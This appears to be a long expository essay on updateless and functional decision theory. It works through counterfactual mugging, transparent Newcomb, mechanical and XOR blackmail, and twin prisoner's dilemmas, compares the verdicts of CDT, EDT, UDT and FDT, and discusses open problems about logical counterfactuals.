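Omega can be an imperfect predictor. Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Paying costs $100 after heads, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of receiving $10,000 after tails by more than one percentage point. If Omega is right 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers, paying and refusing have the same expected value. At 99% accuracy, the expected gain is $4,900 from paying and $50 from refusing.

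Paying Omega is harder to accept than paying the driver, because the traveller got his lift, whereas you get nothing for paying Omega in the world you are in. Nesov also rules out the usual reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so paying earns you no reputation. The coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum physics describe, so almost no copy of you collects the $10,000. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 for refusing.

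One commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin had gone the other way, and Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you and you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely. Both have their probabilities right, but they disagree about which ones should guide the choice. Citing the expected gain of $4,950 doesn't resolve this, because it is calculated with the probabilities from before the toss. That figure does show what an agent would arrange if it expected offers like Omega's. Yudkowsky, whose earlier theory didn't cover the case, made this point in the comments on Dai's post and thought it might force one to accept the updateless answer.

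The answer also depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Someone who would pay Omega can expect (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and someone who would refuse can expect *p* × $10,000. An agent that updates could ignore No-mega once Omega appeared, but an agent following UDT1 can't, so it pays only if its prior puts *p* below about 0.33. Defenders of paying can reasonably reply that the original story doesn't mention No-mega, but they are then taking the prior from the story.

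### Predicting draws from an urn

Dai uses an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent, S, receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability *q* that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. S aims to maximize its average total score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

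There are 252 possible sequences of colours, all equally likely. Suppose that the input is a single red ball. Of the 252 sequences, 126 begin with red, and 56 of those continue with another red while 70 continue with a white. The answer *q* therefore contributes this much to the expected score:

(56/252) × log₂ *q* + (70/252) × log₂(1 − *q*)

The contribution is largest when *q* = 56/126 = 4/9, which is the proportion of red among the nine balls left. In the 126 sequences that begin with white, S never receives this input, so *q* makes no difference to the score. An agent that updated would discard those sequences and double the weight of the others. Doubling both terms doesn't change which *q* is best, so that agent would also answer 4/9.

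Dai prints a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then white three times. S assigns red probabilities of 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and then 0 for the last three balls. An ordinary Bayesian would make the same predictions, which score −7.98 in total. Any other order would give the same total, because the probabilities S assigns to the colours that actually appear always multiply to 1/252. S doesn't need Bayes's theorem to find these predictions. Dai suggests that it could approximate them by generating many random rules for turning histories into predictions and keeping the one with the best average score.

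### When updating makes no difference

The urn calculation works for a whole class of problems. Take an agent that might observe *x*, and hold fixed what it would do on any other observation. By the prior, the expected utility of taking action *a* on observing *x* has two parts:

(probability of *x*) × (expected utility of *a* given *x*) + (contribution of the worlds in which the agent doesn't observe *x*)

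An agent that updates maximises only the expected utility of *a* given *x*. It makes the same decision as an agent that doesn't update if the choice of *a* affects neither the probability of *x* nor the contribution of the other worlds. The urn and the walker's barometer meet this condition. Counterfactual mugging doesn't, because the agent's answer after heads changes the payout after tails. Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't either, because what the traveller would do in the city affects the probability that he gets there.

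AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, states a similar condition using game trees. If every move in the tree is made by either the player or chance, the game ends after finitely many moves, and the player never forgets anything, then the player can update as usual and solve the game by working backwards from the end. Updating can fail if the tree also contains "telepathic robots", whose moves depend on what the player would do at some point, whether or not play reaches that point. It can also fail if the player forgets things, as when a driver can't remember whether he has already passed the first of two identical junctions. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* likewise describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect memory.

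*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example in which Alice receives a card, High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then estimates the probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she sees a Low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows Low cards, he can infer a High card when she doesn't show one, and she loses $1. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only estimate 50%, and she loses 25 cents every time. The case is equivalent to counterfactual mugging even though Bob only needs to know how Alice plays and doesn't read her mind or source code.

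Soares and Fallenstein think that updating is usually the best policy. They point out, however, that an agent that chooses among policies can always choose to act as though it had updated, while an agent that updates can't always act as the best policy requires. So choosing among policies never does worse when judged by the prior, but someone who rejects that standard after the coin has landed need not be persuaded by this.

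An agent that updates could try to get the same results by applying Neal's argument that it might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real person after heads or the simulation after tails, and you care about the real person's money either way. Paying costs $100 in the first case and causes a gain of $10,000 in the second, so even CDT recommends paying. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some simple problems CDT can't reach the policy that is best according to the prior, whichever theory the agent uses to estimate which copy it is, provided the theory meets certain conditions.

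### The missing mathematical intuition

Most of what UDT1 leaves open concerns M, the mathematical intuition. Dai says in the comments that the proposal has "huge gaps", and isn't sure that maximising expected utility makes sense when the uncertainty is about mathematics. McAllister adds that Dai doesn't explain how the intuition works or how much of the programs' source code it can read.

The difficulty is that S is a definite program that returns one particular output on input X. The statement that it returns anything else is false, like the statement that 7 × 8 = 54, but M must still give probabilities for what would happen if it were true. This is easy in counterfactual mugging only because Omega's prediction is stipulated to match whatever output we suppose S returns.

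Vladimir Slepnev's model, which Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes, replaces M with a search for proofs. The agent knows the complete program of a deterministic world and looks for theorems of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility". Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to their retro blackmail case. The search begins with the best outcome, in which the agent loses nothing. The agent can prove that refusing to pay leads to this outcome, because the code the researcher studies would also refuse, so he would not release the virus. It cannot prove the same of paying, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay. The agent therefore refuses.

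The proof search can go wrong because a false statement implies everything. Suppose a program always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. One can prove that it never returns Medium, so one can also prove that if it returned Medium it would get 3. The search may then pick Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein show that this can't happen when the agent being evaluated is itself running the search. If it proved that it wouldn't choose some option, it would choose that option, which is a contradiction. But their result covers only that special case, and the method also needs unlimited power to search for proofs and has trouble with worlds that involve chance.

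*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a partial account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. This could supply some of what M needs, but M also needs an account of what would follow if S returned Medium, and the probability that S will return Medium doesn't provide one.

Even with a working M, someone would have to write the list of worlds and the utility function. Dai suggests listing every mathematical structure by default, following the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them physically exist. Dai considers translating human preferences into preferences about such a list a second major open problem. *Embedded Agency* objects that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation it might face.

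Soares and Fallenstein also consider a way to do without the proofs. They draw a graph like the one for Newcomb's problem, but add a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on its output. The agent then intervenes on this node instead of on its action. FDT relies on a graph of this kind, but nobody has a general method for drawing the arrows, for example when a copy of the algorithm is in a different programming language or an opponent matches the agent's choices only 80% of the time.

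## How functional decision theory treats an observation

Like CDT, FDT uses interventions on a graph, but the arrows represent a broader relation than causal influence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are each adding 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, and neither sends the other a signal. Yet anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

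The two systems need not have a common history. If aliens had discovered arithmetic on their own, their calculators would also display 7336. The match need not be perfect either. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of the machines, but that would only weaken the connection.

Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

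The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the second calculator. She uses a model of the agent, perhaps a mental picture or a simulation, to work out what the agent's decision function returns. The gene that causes both smoking and cancer does not model the agent, so its link with smoking is more like the matching colours. FDT therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking, a combination that neither CDT nor standard EDT recommends.

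Some predictors don't model the agent's decision. In Neal's example, the predictor asked a student only what she studied, and expected her to take both boxes because she studied philosophy. That prediction would have been the same whatever her decision function returned, so by this definition it doesn't depend on the function, and FDT should recommend taking both boxes. *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* offers a test that gives the same answer. A prediction subjunctively depends on an act to the extent that the correlation between them would survive if the agent's source code could be chosen freely. New code could make the student take one box, but she would still be studying philosophy, so the predictor would still expect her to take both.

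Near-copies are harder to classify. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares allow that the twin in a prisoner's dilemma may run a close approximation of the agent's algorithm instead of an exact copy. They concede that a full statement of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough.

### Setting an output instead of an action

CDT and FDT both compare actions by intervening on a model. In the notation used earlier, for an agent that has observed *x*:

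- CDT: choose the action *a* that maximises E[U | O = *x*, do(A = *a*)]
- FDT: choose the action *a* that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G for the graph that shows which variables depend on which. FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that represents the FDT procedure's output for inputs P, G and *x*, just as another variable might represent the value of 6288 + 1048.

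One difference between the formulas is the variable the agent sets. CDT sets A, the physical action. FDT sets the output of the function that produces the action, and everything that depends on this output, including any accurate forecast, changes with it.

CDT and FDT also use the observation differently. CDT conditions on O = *x*, so the agent discards the possibilities that *x* rules out. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets, FDT(P, G, *x*). If the agent observes *y* instead, it keeps the same probabilities and sets FDT(P, G, *y*).

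Suppose the walker with the barometer follows FDT and sees a low reading. She sets her output for "low", which controls what she does only in the worlds where the reading is low. Those worlds contribute 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 to her expected utility if she carries the umbrella and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she leaves it. The worlds with a high reading contribute the same amount either way, so she carries it. If the reading is high, she sets her output for "high". Carrying the umbrella again contributes 3.5, but leaving it contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she leaves it. In both cases she does what an agent that updated would do, although her probability of rain stays at 40%.

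The variable's name can refer to the model that contains it without circularity, because the agent needs only a label for its own output and doesn't have to know the output's value in advance. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. The graph G is a more serious requirement, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has it.

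### Transparent Newcomb, step by step

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. The agent may see the second box full or empty, so the graph has a node for its output in each case, FDT(full) and FDT(empty). An arrow runs from FDT(full) to the prediction, which determines whether the second box is full and therefore which of the two outputs controls what the agent does. Another node, independent of the agent, represents whether the prediction is correct, which it is with probability 0.99.

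Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. To compare the two possible values of FDT(full), it must have a belief about FDT(empty). Let *q* be the probability it assigns to taking both boxes if it found the second one empty.

If FDT(full) is "take one box", an accurate predictor fills the second box and the agent collects $1,000,000. An inaccurate one leaves it empty, and the agent gets $1,000 if it then takes both. The expected payoff is:

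0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10

If FDT(full) is "take both", an accurate predictor leaves the box empty. An inaccurate one fills it, and the agent collects $1,001,000. The expected payoff is:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first term of this last total, $10,010, as "$110,00". The error doesn't affect the result, since taking one box is better by at least $979,010 whatever the value of *q*.

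An agent that finds the second box empty sets FDT(empty) instead. The predictor doesn't forecast this output, so leaving the $1,000 would gain the agent nothing. It takes both boxes, so *q* is 1, and the expected payoffs are then $990,010 and $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures, the first for an agent that binds itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and the second for one that doesn't.

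| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best output for a full box does not depend on what the agent would do with an empty one, and vice versa. The agent can therefore choose the two outputs separately and still get the best row.

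The predictor's rule needs careful wording. In some versions of the problem, she fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, whatever it sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could then make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second is empty and both when it is full. The graph for such a problem contains a loop, in which the forecast determines what the agent sees, which determines the action, which determines the forecast. Meacham avoids the difficulty by banning such policies. If the forecast concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the loop disappears and no ban is needed.

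### Why the empty box still counts

An FDT agent that sees a full box believes it contains $1,000,000. But to evaluate taking both boxes, the agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned "take both" for the input "full". The predictor works out the function's output for that same input before she decides whether to fill the box. If the output were "take both", she would probably have predicted it and left the box empty.

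In that scenario the agent would see an empty box instead of a full one and act on FDT(empty). Only the predictor would have computed the agent's output for "full". The agent's observation depends on the variable it is setting, and an intervention recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

*Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two ways to define the intervention in this step. The first cuts the arrows into a node and then conditions on the node's new value. The second also forgets the values of everything downstream before conditioning. The two definitions agree for a physical action, because its effects lie in the future and the agent can't have observed them yet. They give different results for the hitchhiker, because he already knows he is in town, and whether he is in town depends on whether his algorithm pays. He pays only if the intervention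 makes him forget that he is in town.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to weigh its options without believing that they describe the world. When an agent following CDT faces a perfect predictor, it imagines acting differently while the forecast stays the same, which would make the predictor wrong. An agent following FDT imagines that both its action and its observation were different. Neither scenario is possible, so impossibility alone can't be the objection to FDT. This comparison with CDT is less favourable to FDT when the predictor is only 99% accurate, because a wrong forecast is then unlikely but not impossible. Even with a perfect predictor, the comparison doesn't settle which impossible scenario the agent should use to make its choice.

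### Ambiguities in the published theory

The FDT formula doesn't condition on the observation, but some of the surrounding text suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a general formula for expected utility, which they say all three theories maximise:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a* after observing *x*. The *x* can easily make FDT appear to start from updated probabilities, as CDT and EDT do. The formula for FDT in the transparent Newcomb problem even lists "OBS = full" beside the intervention.

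If the agent conditioned on seeing a full box, it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. The calculation after the displayed formula includes cases where the box is empty, so it can't be conditioning on a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the agent doesn't react to observations by conditioning. The extra term is best read as a slip, or as a reminder of which node the agent sets. MacDermott and colleagues likewise leave the observation out when they write FDT as a formula.

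A third reading falls between these two: the agent forgets only what depends on its output and conditions on everything else. This gives the same verdicts for the hitchhiker and for transparent Newcomb, but not for counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin doesn't depend on the output of the agent's function, so the agent would remember that the coin had landed heads and would refuse to pay. The published formula keeps both outcomes of the coin flip, so the agent pays, as it would under UDT1.

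It is also unclear whether the agent should choose an action or a policy. The published formula chooses one action for the observation the agent has made, and can be called *action-level FDT*. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which "agents actually iterate over policies (mappings from observations to actions) rather than actions", which is *policy-level FDT*. They repeat this preference in a later footnote and add that the difference "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas so far as we can tell". They use the action-level formula because it is easier to explain.

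Choosing an action differs from updating, as MacDermott and colleagues warn in a footnote. In the transparent Newcomb calculation, the agent chose only what to do if it saw a full box, but it still counted the worlds in which the box was empty.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the formula to a blackmail problem adapted from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She therefore starts it if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When it starts, the program sends the agent a letter explaining all this.

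A CDT or EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program because she can foresee this. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse.

An FDT agent that receives the letter chooses its output for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program and the agent loses nothing, so FDT recommends refusing.

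Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. She always starts the program against agents that would pay, but with probability *e* she also starts it against an agent that would refuse. Paying costs $1,000, and refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is cheaper as long as *e* is below 0.1%.

| Chance of wrongly expecting payment | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | FDT recommends |
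|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | refusing |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refusing |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | paying |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09% as an example of a rate at which the agent refuses. They then write that the agent pays at a rate of "0.011%", but refusing at that rate costs only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

The threshold is the blackmailer's demand divided by the damage she threatens. In the original case from Soares and Fallenstein, the demand is $100 million and the damage $150 million, so refusing is the better policy unless the researcher wrongly expects payment more than two thirds of the time. In mechanical blackmail, the predictor must be far more accurate for refusing to be the better policy. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike, paying costs $990 on average and refusing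 costs $10,000, so FDT recommends paying, and an agent following it will sometimes give in to blackmail. The same accuracy was more than enough to justify leaving $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb.

At an error rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in every 10,000 receive the letter anyway. Such an agent knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that paying $1,000 would now save it $1,000,000, but FDT still recommends refusing. The agent wouldn't even want to switch to CDT for this one decision, because it predicts that an agent who switched after receiving a letter would pay, and so the blackmailer would target that agent every time.

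Schwarz thinks this advice is insane. In his version, paying $1 would save you from ruin, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain never to face a similar situation again. FDT recommends not paying, because someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. He replies that you *have* received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Following the advice will therefore ruin almost nobody, but anyone it does ruin is harmed just as much.

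Schwarz also objects to how FDT evaluates refusing. The advantage of refusing comes from scenarios in which no letter arrives, but the agent doesn't refuse anything in those scenarios, so they can't be what would happen *if the agent refused*. He recommends supposing only that FDT returns a certain output for a certain problem, which is what the published formula does. He then asks whether the outputs for other problems stay fixed under that supposition. They do in the transparent Newcomb graph, where no arrow joins FDT(full) to FDT(empty) and *q* keeps its value. If they didn't, FDT would sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

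In another of Schwarz's cases, the observation is that one exists. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children. As with the full box, the son can observe his existence, but it still depends on what the function returns.

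A defender of FDT could reply that the father had different beliefs and observations from the son. In the published formula, the father's decision would then correspond to a different variable, and setting the son's output would leave it unchanged. But if any difference in observations is enough to separate two people's decisions, an FDT agent would also not cooperate with a twin who had merely noticed a crack in the ceiling.

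## Not updating and the choice of counterfactual, told apart

FDT changes CDT in two ways. It stops conditioning on the observation, and it intervenes on a function instead of an act. An agent could make either change without the other, and they account for different verdicts. Leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb depends on not updating, but cooperating with a twin doesn't, because neither twin has observed anything it would need to disregard. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes by adding the agent's policy to the causal graph.

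### A graph with the policy in it

In a *mechanised* causal graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision D is D̃ (read "D tilde"), the rule that gives the agent's action for each observation, so in a problem with a single decision D̃ is the agent's policy. The prediction P likewise has a mechanism P̃.

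In the graph for Newcomb's problem, D̃ has an arrow to D, because the rule produces the decision. It also has an arrow to P̃, because the predictor's forecast depends on the rule. The earlier graph used a "disposition" node for this purpose. The transparent version adds an arrow from P to D, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting.

With these variables, FDT tells an agent to choose the rule d̃ that maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. The agent imposes each possible rule in turn, recomputes everything downstream and compares the results. The formula mentions neither an observation nor a single action, so strictly speaking it describes policy-level FDT. EDT and CDT keep their earlier formulas, with D in place of A. The theories that don't update maximise these quantities:

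- updateless EDT: E[U | D̃ = d̃]
- updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in a graph of physical causes
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in a graph that also shows logical dependence

Updateless CDT and FDT have the same formula, so they can disagree only when their graphs differ. MacDermott and colleagues also describe an "updateful" FDT, which uses the logical graph but still conditions on the observation. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it takes both boxes when the boxes are transparent.

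### Why updateless CDT defects against a twin

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's rule physically influences the forecast. If an agent following updateless CDT imposes the rule of taking one box when it sees both full, the second box is full with probability 0.99. If it imposes the rule of taking both, that probability falls to 0.01. The physical and logical graphs are the same here, so updateless CDT, like FDT, leaves the $1,000.

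Updateless CDT and FDT disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the twins are two programs with the same source code, which a compiler has turned into a policy for each of them separately. In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both policies, so intervening on one agent's policy leaves the twin's unchanged. A policy of defecting therefore earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and updateless CDT recommends it. In FDT's graph, the intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so there is an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. Under FDT, both twins therefore cooperate and each gets $1,000,000.

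Updateless CDT therefore one-boxes only against some predictors. If the predictor examined the agent itself, the agent's policy causally affects her forecast, and updateless CDT recommends taking one box. If she instead ran a stored copy of the agent's source code, as the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail did, she is in effect another twin. The agent's policy then has no causal effect on her forecast, so updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends one box in either case.

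An agent that compares rules but still conditions on seeing a full box will take both boxes, as it would under CDT or EDT. The rule of taking both makes a full box rare, but conditioning keeps only the rare cases in which the predictor erred. An agent that stops conditioning but still intervenes on its physical action also takes both, because the action can't affect the probability that the box is full and taking both is better by $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning to act as it would have precommitted to act. They find it hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while conditioning differs from choosing an action while conditioning.

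### XOR blackmail

EDT and its updateless version also disagree about a letter that Soares and Fallenstein invented. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She then writes to say that she has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

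- the house has no termites, and the owner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the owner will not pay

Logicians call "exactly one of the two" an exclusive or, abbreviated XOR. The predictor never errs, and paying does nothing to the termites.

An owner following EDT takes the letter as given. It implies that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. She pays because she expects to lose $1,000 if she does and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. Knowing her own character perfectly doesn't help her, because the letter links her choice to whether she has termites even if she is nearly certain that she will pay. An owner following CDT refuses, since paying would cost $1,000 and have no effect on whether the house has termites.

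An owner following updateless EDT compares policies by her prior. Suppose that it gives termites a probability of 10%, whichever policy she has.

| On receiving the letter | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

Refusing to pay is $900 cheaper. The policy determines when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites, so an owner who would pay is spending $1,000 to receive good news. Updateless CDT and FDT both reach this answer by the same calculation. CDT also recommends refusing, but a CDT agent with termites thinks the letter would still have come if she had paid, while an FDT agent thinks it would not have.

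The first three columns of verdicts below are those of MacDermott and colleagues, and the last follows from the calculation above.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect | refuse |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | pay |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | refuse |
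| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | refuse |

The last two rows are identical, which counts against the view that FDT needs its special graph. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, which an agent can learn by watching others.

### Where updateless EDT and FDT disagree

Updateless EDT recommends that the owner refuse on the assumption that her policy is no evidence about whether she has termites. Suppose instead that termites are slightly more common among people who would refuse, perhaps because stubborn people neglect their houses. If 10% of those who would pay have termites, updateless EDT recommends refusing only if fewer than 10.09% of those who would refuse have them, and paying if more do. FDT still recommends refusing, because her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites.

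This is the smoking problem with a policy in place of an act, and many philosophers doubt that such problems are well defined. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to abandon the smoking case. To model it, they have to suppose that the gene gives the agent one of two sets of preferences and that the agent can't tell which set it is acting on. They also point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the gene would vanish. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider updateless EDT an adequate substitute for FDT.

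FDT and updateless EDT also disagree in a less contrived case, where the twins are only similar. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* starts from the fact that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and will do so with different shortcuts and different amounts of computing power. Two such approximations are different functions that each depend on the ideal theory but not on each other, so setting the output of one leaves the other unchanged. FDT therefore recommends defecting, for the same reason that CDT does. Updateless EDT relies only on the correlation between the agents' choices. If these match 90% of the time, the expected value of cooperating is $900,000 and that of defecting is $101,000, so updateless EDT recommends cooperating.

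An FDT agent can assign some probability *c* to the other agent running exactly the same function. With these payoffs, cooperating is better by *c* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so FDT recommends it whenever *c* exceeds 0.1%. The essay argues that so many approximations are possible that *c* will be below that threshold. That seems plausible for programs that two teams wrote independently, but not for two installations of one program. A commenter adds that a logical node is a practical way to model what happens when one decides, and that an agent need not draw a separate node for every tiny difference. But if the agent may merge nodes whenever two programs usually agree, FDT becomes much more like updateless EDT.

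*Operationalizing FDT* gives an example where conditioning looks worse. Early in life, you find a proof that either you will die soon or you will set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on your death, logical or otherwise. A version of the theory that conditions on logical facts recommends burning the $10, and a version that cuts the incoming arrows recommends keeping it. The essay leaves open whether the case is possible, because you would usually learn such a thing from a trustworthy predictor, and these agents don't update on what they hear.

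### If the function had returned something else

According to an exchange quoted in the essay on realistic twins, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's surgery on graphs. He hopes instead for a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and then conditions on "my function returns this output". MacDermott and colleagues still prefer to class UDT with FDT, because UDT and updateless EDT seem to give different answers about smoking. The classification is partly a matter of taste, since neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition.

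Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator called "true", which takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where the sentence holds, but they don't know how to define it. They mention Dai's alternative in a footnote, but note that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences. An agent that has proved that its function returns "cooperate" gives "defect" a probability of zero, so conditioning on "defect" with the usual formula means dividing by zero. They therefore take the graph as given, which leaves open how to find it. For physical causes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to work out much of the structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done this for logical dependence, and MacDermott and colleagues write that we can't yet say how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know,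 "even in principle".

*Operationalizing FDT* suggests finding the graph's arrows from patterns of independence, as statisticians do with physical variables. This requires probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1, so an agent that knows too much would have to rewind its beliefs to an earlier state. Alternatively, it could measure how much the shortest proofs of two facts have in common. The procedure still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a related obstacle for agents that search for proofs. If we assume that the agent took an action, we can infer that its search succeeded, which is reasoning backwards from effect to cause. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows into the action prevents this, but logic has no good equivalent yet.

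Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, raised three worries about these suppositions in his 2018 review. First, mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime number, to derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then anything would be true if FDT recommended two boxes, including that the second box contains a round square. Second, the resulting beliefs may be incoherent, because an agent that remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic should be certain of whatever follows from them, including its function's actual output. Third, the supposition is about a function that anyone might compute anywhere, rather than about one event at one time.

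In reply to the first worry, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent needs to answer only limited questions, such as how a particular forecast would change. They add that people manage this reasonably well, and that mathematicians can discuss what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. These examples show that such reasoning is possible, but not whose answer is right when two people disagree. The second worry also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of James Joyce's covers FDT. The theorem derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz objects that it assumes coherent probabilities, and also that it assumes supposing an act means supposing that the act happens, which isn't so when FDT evaluates refusing blackmail.

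Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents could exist, so this supposes nothing impossible. The proposal works well in Newcomb's problem, since an agent of another kind would have received another forecast, but it fails with twins, because one twin could have been another kind of agent while the other stayed the same. On a physical reading, Schwarz's suggestion amounts to updateless CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They reject it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function gets the different function's output.

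### When does a process compute the agent's function?

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which arrows belong in FDT's graph. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a foreign calculator that displays the same results as ours, but with a minus sign exactly where ours has none. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different functions if it means the same. Their physical properties alone therefore don't determine which function each computes, because that also depends on how we read the display. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so whether FDT recommends one box or two would depend on an arbitrary interpretation.

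The calculator example is a weak objection. Whatever the sign means, both displays would be different if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, and FDT needs only this dependence. A predictor who knew the foreign notation could use either machine. MacAskill's more general point is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, one can map almost any complicated process onto almost any algorithm. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function under some mapping, then supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. FDT still needs an account of computation that excludes such accidental matches, even though anyone who thinks that minds are computations needs one too.

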